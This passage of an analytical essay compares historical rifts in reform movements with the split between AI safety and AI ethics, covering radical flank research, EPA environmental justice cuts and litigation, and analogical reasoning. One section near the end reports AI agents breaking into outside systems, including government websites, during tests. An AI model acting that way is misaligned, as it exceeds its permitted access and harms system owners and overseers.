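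Harrison's interviews cannot show how much harm this resistance did, since environmental justice staff have a reason to blame their colleagues, and the legal limits were real. Her account is more convincing because she also spent hours in meetings, where she could watch the resistance as it happened.

### What the Trump administration cancelled

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked both of Biden's orders, and the next day he revoked Clinton's with *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025). E&E News' *Trump scraps Clinton EJ order, calling it ‘discrimination’* noted that Clinton's order had lasted through four later presidencies, including Trump's first. Peggy Shepard, who runs the New York group WE ACT for Environmental Justice, said the decision was "turning the clock back on decades of work".

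In February EPA put 168 environmental justice employees on leave, saying their work "did not relate to the agency's statutory duties or grant work", according to Inside Climate News' *With Latest Round of Terminations, Trump Administration Continues Dismantling EPA’s Environmental Justice* (2025). However, their office was managing $3 billion in grants under a statute. On 12 March the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, ordered the closure of the office and of the environmental justice divisions in EPA's ten regions. By July, EPA had dismissed 280 staff who worked on environmental justice or diversity and moved another 195 to other offices (EPA, 2025). It abolished 29 more headquarters posts in August. The agency's total workforce was also shrinking, from 16,155 employees in January to an expected 12,448.

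Counts of the cancelled grants vary because they cover different programmes and dates. The fullest count comes from an EPA official's April 2025 court filing, reported in E&E News' *EPA aims to block almost 800 Biden-era grants*. The agency had told about 377 recipients that their grants were cancelled and planned to tell about 404 more. The cancellations covered all of the roughly 350 block grants made under the 2022 law. Earthjustice's *Trump’s EPA Cancelled 350 Environmental Justice Grants* describes one that promised $20 million to PUSH Buffalo, a community group in New York State, for 150 neighbourhood hubs where people could shelter during blackouts.

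Zeldin argued that environmental justice had mostly been "an excuse to fund left-wing activists" and that the money should have gone directly to cleaning up pollution. Some of it did fund organising and training, so the complaint had some basis. But EPA did not limit its cuts to those grants. Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Cuts Target Disadvantaged Communities, Analysis Shows* found that the agency had cancelled a grant that would have brought clean drinking water to a poor community with no connection to a local utility. EPA said the project no longer supported the administration's priorities.

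### The court cases

Grant recipients have had more success showing that the cancellations were illegal than getting the money. The main case began in South Carolina in March 2025, when several nonprofits and cities sued. The government did not contest their claim that it had broken the law on administrative procedure, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Sustainability Institute v. Trump*. In May, Judge Richard Gergel ordered it to restore 32 grants from several agencies.

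In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, overturned his order. It reasoned that a grant is essentially a contract, and that a claim for money owed under a federal contract belongs in the specialised Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money for a broken agreement but generally cannot make an agency reopen a programme. The Fourth Circuit left the plaintiffs one other argument, that the government had unlawfully ended an entire programme that Congress required it to run.

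Gergel accepted that argument on 11 June 2026. He called EPA's termination of the block grants "arbitrary and capricious and unlawful", according to Smart Cities Dive, but thought it impractical to make the agency restart them. EPA then announced that it would make no new grants and would keep terminating existing ones. On 22 July Gergel ordered it to run the programme until 30 September, when the law's funding period ended.

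EPA appealed, saying that the programme's money and staff were already gone (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause*). On 20 August a panel of the Fourth Circuit suspended Gergel's order by two votes to one. The plaintiffs asked the full court to reconsider and asked Gergel to pause the deadline, because the government could otherwise win by letting it pass (Inside Climate News, *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding*). The deadline has since passed, and the appeal still seemed undecided in late October.

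A second lawsuit, on behalf of all 350 recipients, has stalled over whether any money is left to recover. In July 2025 Congress took back the programme's "unobligated" funds, which EPA had not yet committed to anyone. EPA had promised most of the $2.8 billion to recipients before it cancelled their grants, and the two sides disagree over whether the recipients can still get that money. A judge in Washington dismissed the suit in August 2025. In July 2026 an appeals court set aside the dismissal and told the judge to decide first whether Congress had made the case moot, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Appalachian Voices v. EPA* (2025).

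The same appeals court gave recipients of a separate set of clean-energy grants a better result in August 2026. It found, by six votes to four, that the administration had probably acted unlawfully when it ended billions of dollars of grants, and it barred EPA from taking the money back. It suspended the ruling so that the government could go to the Supreme Court, JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reported. Those recipients had a stronger position from the start because the government had already moved their money into accounts at Citibank.

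State laws do not depend on the president's orders. A 2020 New Jersey law requires the state to refuse permits for some new polluting plants in communities that already carry a heavy burden of pollution. California and Washington have laws that reserve carbon-market revenue for polluted communities, and Washington voters rejected a repeal in 2024. In April 2025 Trump told his attorney general to act against state climate and environmental justice policies that hold back energy production, but the federal government would have to persuade a court or Congress to override state laws. These laws protect only the residents of the states that pass them, and Alabama, where residents of Shiloh have been asking for help with flooding, has no comparable law.

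### Who defended the programmes

Several large conservation organisations opposed the cuts, which they might not have done if the rift of 1990 had stayed as wide. Within three days of Trump's inauguration, Margot Brown of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which had received one of the 1990 letters, condemned the loss of "hard-earned generational progress like Justice40" in EDF's *Executive Orders Undo Generational Progress, Threaten Rights of Millions* (2025). In April the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists joined a community group, California Communities Against Toxics, in suing over the removal of government websites that mapped pollution and poverty.

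Lawyers gave the most substantial help. Earthjustice, which began as the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, helped bring the suit for all 350 recipients. It called the suit its first class action, a case that a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position (Earthjustice, *Our First Class Action Lawsuit Takes on Trump Administration*). The Southern Environmental Law Center worked on both cases. Their clients included the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, Air Alliance Houston and Downwinders at Risk, according to the plaintiffs' brief (Appalachian Voices et al., 2025). SWOP had complained about conservationists who did not consult the people affected, but lawyers have to follow their clients' instructions.

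Still, the cuts were a fairly easy test of the relationship. The conservation organisations opposed the administration on many other subjects and could fight these cuts without giving up any of their own goals, and on the costly quarrel reading a shared opponent should bring groups together. They also did not have to share their own money, since the grants came from the government. Their response is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a community's interests conflicted with a conservation campaign, as at El Malpais or on Hopi land.

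Local relations could be much worse. The same month the Sierra Club sued over the pollution maps, Bullard called for a vote of no confidence over the club's broken promises to Shiloh.

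## Do splits help or hurt reform?

After decades of mistrust, large conservation organisations and environmental justice groups both opposed the federal cuts of 2025. They might have achieved more if they had never fallen out. But some researchers think a movement can benefit from its divisions, because people who dislike its radicals may view its moderates more favourably.

A *radical flank effect* is the effect that a movement's radicals have on the support its moderates receive. It is positive if, for example, a group that blocks motorways makes the public friendlier to a group that writes reports, and negative if the report writers lose support because of the blockade. The sociologist Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines radicalism by how legitimate outsiders consider a group's aims, language and tactics, so whether a group counts as radical depends on the audience.

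Factional conflict, in which groups spend their time and money on each other, is different from the effect radicals have on moderates. It can happen between two organisations that outsiders find equally moderate, and radicals can help or harm moderates they have never spoken to. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) add in *Infighting and Insurrection* that arguing doesn't have to end in a split. The National Organization for Women lost a group of conservative members from Ohio when it decided to support abortion rights, but many other movements have argued for years and stayed together.

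Most of this research is about how radicals affect moderates. Francione's complaint that welfare reform entrenches animal farming concerns the effect of moderates on radicals, and few of the studies below can test it.

### How radicals might affect moderates

The simplest explanation for a positive effect is contrast. The activist magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022) calls it "fairly intuitive" that a moderate group seems reasonable next to an extreme one.

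Officials or employers who fear a movement's radicals may settle with its moderates to calm things down, even if nobody likes the moderates any better. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, cite research finding that American unions' demands for collective bargaining and an eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had organised.

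Radicals can also hurt moderates. Voters may blame the whole movement for a riot, the police may use it as an excuse to arrest moderates too, and cautious supporters may stay home.

A split could help or hurt reform through its effect on funding. A foundation that worries about radicals may give more to moderates, but groups that apply to the same foundation have a reason to disparage each other. Ghaziani and Kretschmer report that dissent flares when organisations compete for money, media attention and members. The competition can also push leaders to change their position, which leaves activists unsure what the organisation stands for.

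### Donations to civil rights organisations

In a 1988 book, Haines tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by comparing the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. This income included gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and the government. He ranked the organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical. If white donors had turned against the whole movement because of its radicals, the moderates' income should have fallen.

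The moderate civil rights organisations' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards. Outside income for the movement as a whole grew sharply in the 1960s, while SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical organisations Haines studied, generally lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. He also argued that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which met long-standing moderate demands, during a crisis that the radicals had helped to create.

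Haines's data are poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of the income figures. Haines also had no figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, although his argument depends on the fear they caused. The moderates' income might have risen anyway, because civil rights became a much bigger national issue in those years.

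Donors are also only one audience. Chenoweth and Schock cite a study by Omar Wasow of thousands of US counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that people who lived near violent protests were more likely to vote Republican, while nonviolent protests moved votes to the Democrats. This and the finding about donors could both be true. A liberal foundation in New York may have responded to a riot by giving money to the NAACP, while a homeowner a few miles from the riot voted for a candidate who promised law and order.

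### Schisms and armed wings

The most cited evidence on factions comes from the sociologist William Gamson, who studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. About 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought, according to Abigail Fuller's summary. Groups that formally split did worse, and Gamson wrote that the "sorry reputation of factionalism is a deserved one".

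Several researchers have reanalysed Gamson's data with better statistical methods. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, lists two reanalyses that again linked success to the absence of factions. But according to Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, the sociologist Jack Goldstone found that national crises affected a group's success, while its organisation and tactics did not. Failure may also cause schisms at least as often as schisms cause failure, because members of a losing group have more reason to quarrel and leave.

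Gamson's measure misses anything short of a formal split, and it counts every split as a loss. The women who left the National Organization for Women founded the Women's Equity Action League, which gave a home to feminists uncomfortable with the politics of abortion, some of whom might otherwise have left feminism. *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (Olzak and Ryo, 2007) found that the civil rights movement protested more when its organisations had more varied goals, and was more likely to get the policies it wanted when they used more varied tactics. A study of the nuclear disarmament movement, to which the freeze campaign belonged, found that disputes drained some organisations and energised others.

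Gamson also looked for a flank effect. In his sample, groups that used disruptive or violent tactics tended to succeed, but they did not seem to improve the chances of less militant groups with the same general cause.

Chenoweth and Schock examined the extreme case, in which an armed group fights a government while an unarmed campaign tries to bring it down. They used 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group alongside them, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). If armed groups made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven, so the figures don't prove that they did harm. The gap was wider when the armed group had emerged from within the campaign (12 of 29 succeeded), but it was no longer significant once Chenoweth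 and Schock controlled for other factors.

They did find a possible indirect harm. At their peak, campaigns with an armed group drew about 50,000 people on average, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after allowing for the country's population. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed. However, the low turnout may have come first and led some activists to take up arms. Chenoweth (2023) later reviewed the wider research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organised armed violence appears to reduce a movement's chances, while the effects of unarmed violence, such as rioting, are less clear.

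None of these campaigns looks much like a dispute over technology policy, but they still help test the claim that a frightening ally always helps. The threat was as strong as it could be, and there was no sign of an overall benefit.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

It is hard to separate what radicals want from how they behave in historical cases, because the groups with the most extreme demands often use the most extreme tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated the two in a pair of online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. Independently of its goal, the group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw animal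 blood over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it from 1 to 7.

Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about marches. The radical group's own support was lower when it used radical tactics (2.99 against 3.94). Whether its aims were radical made no significant difference to support for the moderates, although people disliked the radical group even more for radical aims than for radical tactics.

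The second experiment gave 1,656 people a similar choice of climate groups. When one group damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and people were more willing to act on its behalf. Again, only the tactics mattered. In both experiments the gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and support for the broader cause did not fall.

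Readers saw the two groups within minutes of each other, so they were more likely to contrast them than they would be in ordinary life. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really the same.

Later studies disagree about how radicals affect the rest of their movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that extreme protests lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax and did not increase support for a more moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider climate movement. All of these studies find that radicals make themselves unpopular.

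### Two weeks around the M25

A survey of real protests gives the best idea of how large the effect might be. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway that circles London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a research group, knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2024) reports the results. Simpson also worked on the two experiments, so the survey is not entirely independent of them.

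Average support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on a seven-point scale. This is equivalent to six people in every hundred moving up one step, say from "neither support nor oppose" to "tend to support", while the rest did not change. The share of people who supported the group's goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, which Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* equates to about 2 million people.

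Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from an organisation that pays for disruptive protest, presents those 2 million people as evidence of the radical flank effect. But a UN climate conference, COP27, was in the news from 6 to 18 November, and Social Change Lab accepts that it could explain the general rise. The evidence for a flank effect is narrower. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil between the two surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each extra point of awareness. Average awareness rose from 2.71 to 2.92, so the calculation is:

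- total rise in support = 4.41 − 4.35 = 0.06
- rise in awareness = 2.92 − 2.71 = 0.21
- rise in support that goes with awareness = 0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

Only about a third of the increase, or two people in a hundred moving up one step, is associated with awareness of the protests. If the same third applied to the 2 million, the figure would fall to roughly 650,000. The association is also weak. Judging by the reported test statistic, changes in awareness account for only about half of one percent of the variation in how people's support changed.

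The result is still unlikely to be a fluke, since a link this strong would appear less than one time in a hundred if there were no real relationship. It is harder to say whether the protests caused it, because the survey had no comparison group that missed the news. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for another reason. Social Change Lab replies that such people should also have become keener on climate policies, and the survey found no such link. Awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly lower support for those policies, though the difference could easily be chance.

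People who became more aware of the protests were also no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Respondents answered questions about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. The second survey took place about ten days after the first, so it cannot show whether any change in attitudes lasted a year. The results still make a large, immediate backlash against Friends of the Earth unlikely, even though the blockade annoyed many drivers.

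### Does AI safety have a radical flank?

Some people in AI safety now want to build a mass movement. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems and organises protests. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That month, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would hurt the experts who lobby officials quietly.

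Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He thinks this is "very unlikely" in AI safety, because the same funders would probably pay for both the movement and the policy organisations. Opponents could easily find the connection. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss advice they can trace to the big donors. The public also knows little about AI safety, so a protest that goes wrong could be the first thing many people hear about it.

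Leicht also worries that organised support looks fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the opposition came from ordinary voters. If AI safety donors had been paying to organise those voters, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them as hired. He would rather see narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as the youth organisation Encode.

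The experiments support part of this argument. Simpson and colleagues also expect moderates to suffer if opponents can tie them to radicals, and nobody told their participants that the two groups shared a donor. But the experiments also suggest that Leicht may be worrying about the wrong thing. Radical tactics changed people's view of the moderates, but radical aims, such as a demand to stop building advanced AI, did not reduce support for the moderate group in either experiment. As long as AI protesters mostly hold rallies and write books, they may not help or harm moderates much, though that could change quickly if somebody damaged a data centre.

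The opposite argument starts from how little expert lobbying has achieved. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for campaigners to build a coalition in unions, churches and town halls around a shared fear of concentrated power. A coalition whose members had their own reasons for joining would be harder to dismiss as a donor's creation. Central planning need not discredit a campaign either, since the nuclear freeze campaign became a mass movement even though a handful of organisations launched it.

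Such a coalition would probably include people from AI ethics, and Leicht sees this as a risk. He expects worries about jobs, the environment, bias and discrimination to take over the movement, because they are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Someone in AI ethics might call that success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports a suggestion that the groups could meet regularly until they find a common aim, but also that many people doubt they would.

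### Why neither camp is the other's flank

It is hard to say which of the two AI camps would count as the radical flank of the other. Chenoweth and Schock list three things that can make a group radical: its methods, how much change it wants, and its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. Both camps mostly use the same methods, such as research papers, open letters and lobbying. On the other two counts, the answer depends on who is judging. To a legislator, AI safety looks like the radical side, because a worldwide halt to training is a much bigger change than an audit for biased hiring software. An AI company may see AI ethics as the radical side, because the company can hire safety researchers and carry on, whereas critics such as Emily Bender reject much of what it says about its products.

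A flank effect also needs an audience that sees the two groups as parts of one cause. Scott Aaronson's confusion of the two fields suggests that some outsiders do. But Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* suggests that the attention radical climate groups attract helps moderate ones most when both complain about similar things. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone does not necessarily become more interested in welfare software. Bender's following grew after the extinction warnings of 2023, which could be a flank effect but could equally reflect the growing interest in AI that year.

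The research on flanks therefore applies better to protesters and policy experts within AI safety than to the split between AI safety and AI ethics. Gamson's finding on schisms does not fit this split well either, because it concerns organisations that broke apart, and the two camps were never part of the same organisation.

Public criticism between the camps might help one of them. Chenoweth and Schock describe a study of the Texas women's movement in which moderates won over politicians by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. When Bender and her co-authors attacked the pause letter, they may have made their own proposals look more sober to some regulators. But the Texas moderates had politicians ready to reward them, whereas several news stories about the letter were about the quarrel itself.

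## How far the precedents carry over to AI

The Texas women's movement differed from the AI camps in many ways, most of which don't matter to the comparison. Its location, for example, is irrelevant, because its moderates would have gained as much from disowning its radicals in Ohio. But disowning them would have achieved nothing without politicians ready to reward the moderates, so the presence of those politicians does matter. Philosophers have tried to explain why only some differences undermine an analogy.

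### What makes an analogy evidence

An argument from analogy compares a better-known case, the *source*, with the case in question, the *target*. Because the two share some features, the arguer infers that the target also has a further feature of the source. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons.

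Counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats Peter Achinstein's example that "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "has the same length as" does among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

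The philosopher Mary Hesse pictured an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Similarities between the cases run across the table, and she called them horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect features within one case, as a cause connects to its effect. In 1966 she set three conditions for a good argument:

1. The two cases share features that people can observe, and not only an abstract structure.
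2. In the source, the shared features are causally connected to the feature that the arguer wants to infer, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks something essential to the source.

These conditions are a little too strict. Mathematicians argue from structure alone, and Benjamin Franklin had no causal theory in 1749 when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. Metal points attracted electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can justify testing an idea even when it cannot show that the idea is true.

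Paul Bartha, another philosopher of science, objected that Hesse still relied too heavily on horizontal similarity. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* describes his "articulation model", which concentrates on the vertical relations in the source. For the AI split, this means that anyone who cites a precedent should first say what caused or closed the older rift, then ask whether the same cause is at work in AI. John Norton doubts that any general rule can replace knowledge of the particular case, so each reading of a precedent has to be tested separately.

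### Testing the five readings

The exclusion reading usually begins with a similarity in membership. Critics describe AI safety as mostly male, white and wealthy, much like the staff of the big conservation organisations in 1990. But the make-up of that staff mattered because the organisations raised money in communities of color and backed laws about land without consulting the people who used it. In AI, the corresponding cause would be AI safety groups controlling money or laws that AI ethics groups, or the people they speak for, depend on. There is some evidence of such control over access to officials, such as the agenda of the British summit in 2023, but only fragments of evidence about money. The analogy is therefore a good reason to add up the grants each camp receives, but it does not show what the totals would be.

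The explanation that rifts come from disagreement over policy carries over to AI more easily, because such disagreement is not specific to coal or Arizona. People who expect different results from a policy will keep fighting over it whoever runs their organisations. The Hopi council, for example, banned the Sierra Club even though the club had Native organisers.

The division-of-labour interpretation carries over to the many topics on which the two AI fields do not overlap. It fails where one group's remedy undoes the other's, as the waiting period for sterilisation did.

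People who see the split between AI safety and AI ethics as a harmful quarrel hope that a shared opponent will bring the two camps together. A shared opponent did unite climate campaigners, who could attack the governments that refused to pay for loss and damage because none of them worked for those governments. This essential condition is missing in AI, because many people in AI safety work for the AI companies that would be the shared opponent.

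If AI safety and AI ethics were never one movement, the suffrage split of 1869 is a poor guide, because that quarrel broke up an organisation both sides had founded. That would not mean the AI camps cannot unite, since SANE and the nuclear freeze campaign merged despite having different founders and starting more than twenty years apart.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Where the line fell | Substantive disagreement | Repair tried | Did it last? |
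|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental justice | Race and class | Wild land or people's health and livelihoods | Hiring and a small organising programme | For decades, until trust broke down over Shiloh |
| Feminism | Race and class | Equality with men or help for the worst-off women first | Shared leadership of a march in 2004 | Resentment was public again by 2014 |
| Animals | Status, more than race or sex | Whether better farms delay the end of farming | None between the two camps | There was nothing to last |
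| Climate adaptation | Profession, and rich against poor countries | Whether preparing for warming weakens emission cuts | Equal priority in UN agreements | The status lasted but little money followed |
| Climate justice | Mostly rich against poor countries | Carbon trading, and who should pay | A joint campaign for a disaster fund | For over a decade, on the fund alone |
| Nuclear weapons | Credentials and access to officials | Managing the weapons or abolishing them | A meeting of experts and activists in 1983 | It settled little even at the time |
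| Pandemics | Rich against poor countries | Whether to bind companies to share vaccines | A contract system for flu | Fifteen years so far, for flu alone |

Several analogies that support the same conclusion make a stronger argument than one, but only if they are independent. These seven overlap. The Sierra Club appears in both the first and fifth rows, three rows concern the environment, and three depend on the same bargaining between rich and poor countries. The seven probably amount to four or five independent pieces of evidence.

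### What seven rifts cannot show

A demographic gap, counting nationality, appears in five of the seven cases (71%). This does not show that a movement is heading for a rift when its leaders differ in race, class or nationality from the people they speak for, or that AI safety's narrow membership explains its quarrel with AI ethics, because the table includes only movements that had a rift. Estimating how often demographic gaps lead to rifts would also require counting the movements that had such a gap and stayed together.

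Suppose, purely for illustration, that a historian found 21 reform movements without a rift, and that 15 of them also had a demographic gap:

| | Rift | No rift | Total | Share with a rift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic gap | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| No gap | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% |

In this version the gap makes no difference. Now suppose that only 5 of the 21 had a gap. The left-hand column stays exactly as it was, but the results change:

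- with a gap: 5 ÷ (5 + 5) = 50%
- without a gap: 2 ÷ (2 + 16) ≈ 11%

In the second version, a gap would make a rift four and a half times as likely. If we knew only that 7 of the 28 movements had split, we would give any one of them a 25% chance of having split. Learning that it had a gap should leave that estimate at 25% in the first version and raise it to 50% in the second. The seven histories are the same in both versions, so we cannot use them to tell which is closer to the truth.

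Nobody seems to have counted how often gaps occur without rifts. They may be common, since most of the 286 organisations in Strolovitch's survey did less for their worst-off members and it's unlikely that most of them split over it, but she did not count splits. The left-hand column is also somewhat unreliable. Writers pay attention to who runs a movement once people start to complain about it, so a gap is easier to find after a rift. If the adaptation dispute was really between professions, the figure falls from five in seven to four in seven, or 57%.

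The choice of cases is less of a problem for studying how rifts close, because the AI split is already a rift, like the seven cases. But rifts are lasting by definition, so a quarrel settled in six months could not have entered the table. The table therefore makes repair look harder than it usually is.

### AI Impacts on environmentalism

Jeffrey Heninger borrowed from history more carefully in his work for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He asked why environmentalism became one of the most partisan issues in the United States and what AI safety could learn from that. Both American parties supported environmental causes in the 1980s, and environmentalism is still bipartisan in some countries in Europe and democratic East Asia, so he could compare the partisan case with similar ones that turned out differently.

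Heninger also proposed a cause of the partisanship. According to a summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Several flawed attempts at legislation then gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans. He points to a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries and to the Kyoto Protocol, whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected. He thinks the resulting partisanship won no extra public support, made laws harder to pass and made policy swing from one president to the next. Such a swing hurt environmental justice groups in 2025.

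In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger recommends that AI safety advocates find allies in both parties, keep factual claims separate from policy demands, and avoid taking positions on unrelated causes. He warns that it is risky to learn too much from one case. He blames fossil fuel companies more than environmentalists, but he concentrates on the environmentalists because other activists can copy or avoid what they did.

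The comparison shows that partisanship was not inevitable, but it does not show that the activists' choices caused it, because the United States also differs from Europe and East Asia in its party system and its oil industry. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* says that Heninger's report has "critical flaws" and that the reviewer would have recommended rejecting it for an academic conference.

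Heninger warns against letting AI safety seem to belong to one party, which might happen if it adopted the whole programme of AI ethics. But he also wants AI safety to befriend people who are culturally very different from its present members. A joint campaign for a single law would follow both pieces of advice, while a merged platform would follow only the second.

### Professional fields

The people who signed the 1990 letter to the Group of Ten lived near the pollution or represented people who did. AI safety and AI ethics are mostly professions, whose members publish papers, apply for grants and can change field when they change jobs. This makes some parts of the rift easier to repair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend joint work on such problems and leave open whether anyone can or should merge the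 two communities or their philosophies. Land claimants and wilderness campaigners at El Malpais had no such shared problem to work on.

It also weakens the exclusion reading's remedy. If AI safety funders gave AI ethics researchers half their board seats, a family that had lost its welfare payments to faulty software would still have no vote. Some people affected by AI are in a similar position to the residents of Shiloh, but few of them belong to either camp. The closest precedents are the disputes among professionals over adaptation and arms control, which suggest that professionals can keep a quarrel going for a long time without a constituency.

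### Critics on the payroll

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* explains why AI safety researchers are so close to the companies they worry about. Heninger argues that these researchers and AI developers mostly share a belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best tool for reaching it. They differ mainly over how hard it will be to make AGI share human values. He divides environmentalists into those who want less economic activity, those who want other energy sources, and those who want cleaner fossil fuels. He thinks only the last group would go to the same parties as oil executives, and that AI safety researchers, who regularly join or found AI companies, resemble that group.

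In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Laura Weidinger, whose finding about toxic speech and bias Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, was among those who added a comment. AI ethics also has current and former company insiders, including Gebru and Mitchell.

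This difference counts against an alliance aimed at the companies, since one partner would be campaigning against its own employers and friends. It gives some support to AI ethics researchers who suspect AI safety of serving the industry, much as SWOP distrusted organisations that took money from Exxon. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI companies pursue large benefits that make restraint harder to argue for. But employees have a power that outside protesters lack, since 1,386 engineers and researchers could withhold their work much as Indonesia could withhold its viruses.

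### Facts that events may settle

The AI rift could in principle narrow in response to evidence, because events can show whether AI systems escape their developers' control. Evidence could not have settled Singer and Francione's disagreement, since no experiment will show whether it is wrong to kill a well-treated hen. This difference is the one that most favours repairing the AI rift, provided that people respond to the evidence.

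In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests, including government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 14 September, two left-wing American publications drew opposite lessons. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that apocalyptic talk draws attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The two outlets presumably have similar readers and politics, so this looks more like disagreement than exclusion, although two articles prove very little.

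The best-known critics have not changed their position. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. People in AI safety can see a break-in by an AI agent as a system acting outside its developers' control, while people in AI ethics can see it as a company carelessly testing a faulty product. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes this split in reactions to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The first reaction was shock, and then others answered that the developers had deliberately switched off the safeguards for a test. Evidence will also not resolve the difference in values.

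### A shorter clock

Older movements took decades to mend their rifts. The suffrage associations reunited after 21 years, UN climate negotiators took about two decades to give adaptation equal standing with mitigation, and small island states waited 31 years for a loss and damage fund. The public quarrel over AI is less than four years old, and *Pacing the Frontier*, by AI company employees, reports that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research.

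AI's rapid development makes repairs that depend on slowly earned trust, such as the Sierra Club's local organising programme, less likely to work. It favours narrow agreements that people can reach while they still distrust each other, like the flu contracts, although even those took more than four years from Indonesia's refusal. Rapid development also brings the factual evidence sooner, but the camps might agree about the danger only when too little time is left to act.

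### Joint statements in 2026

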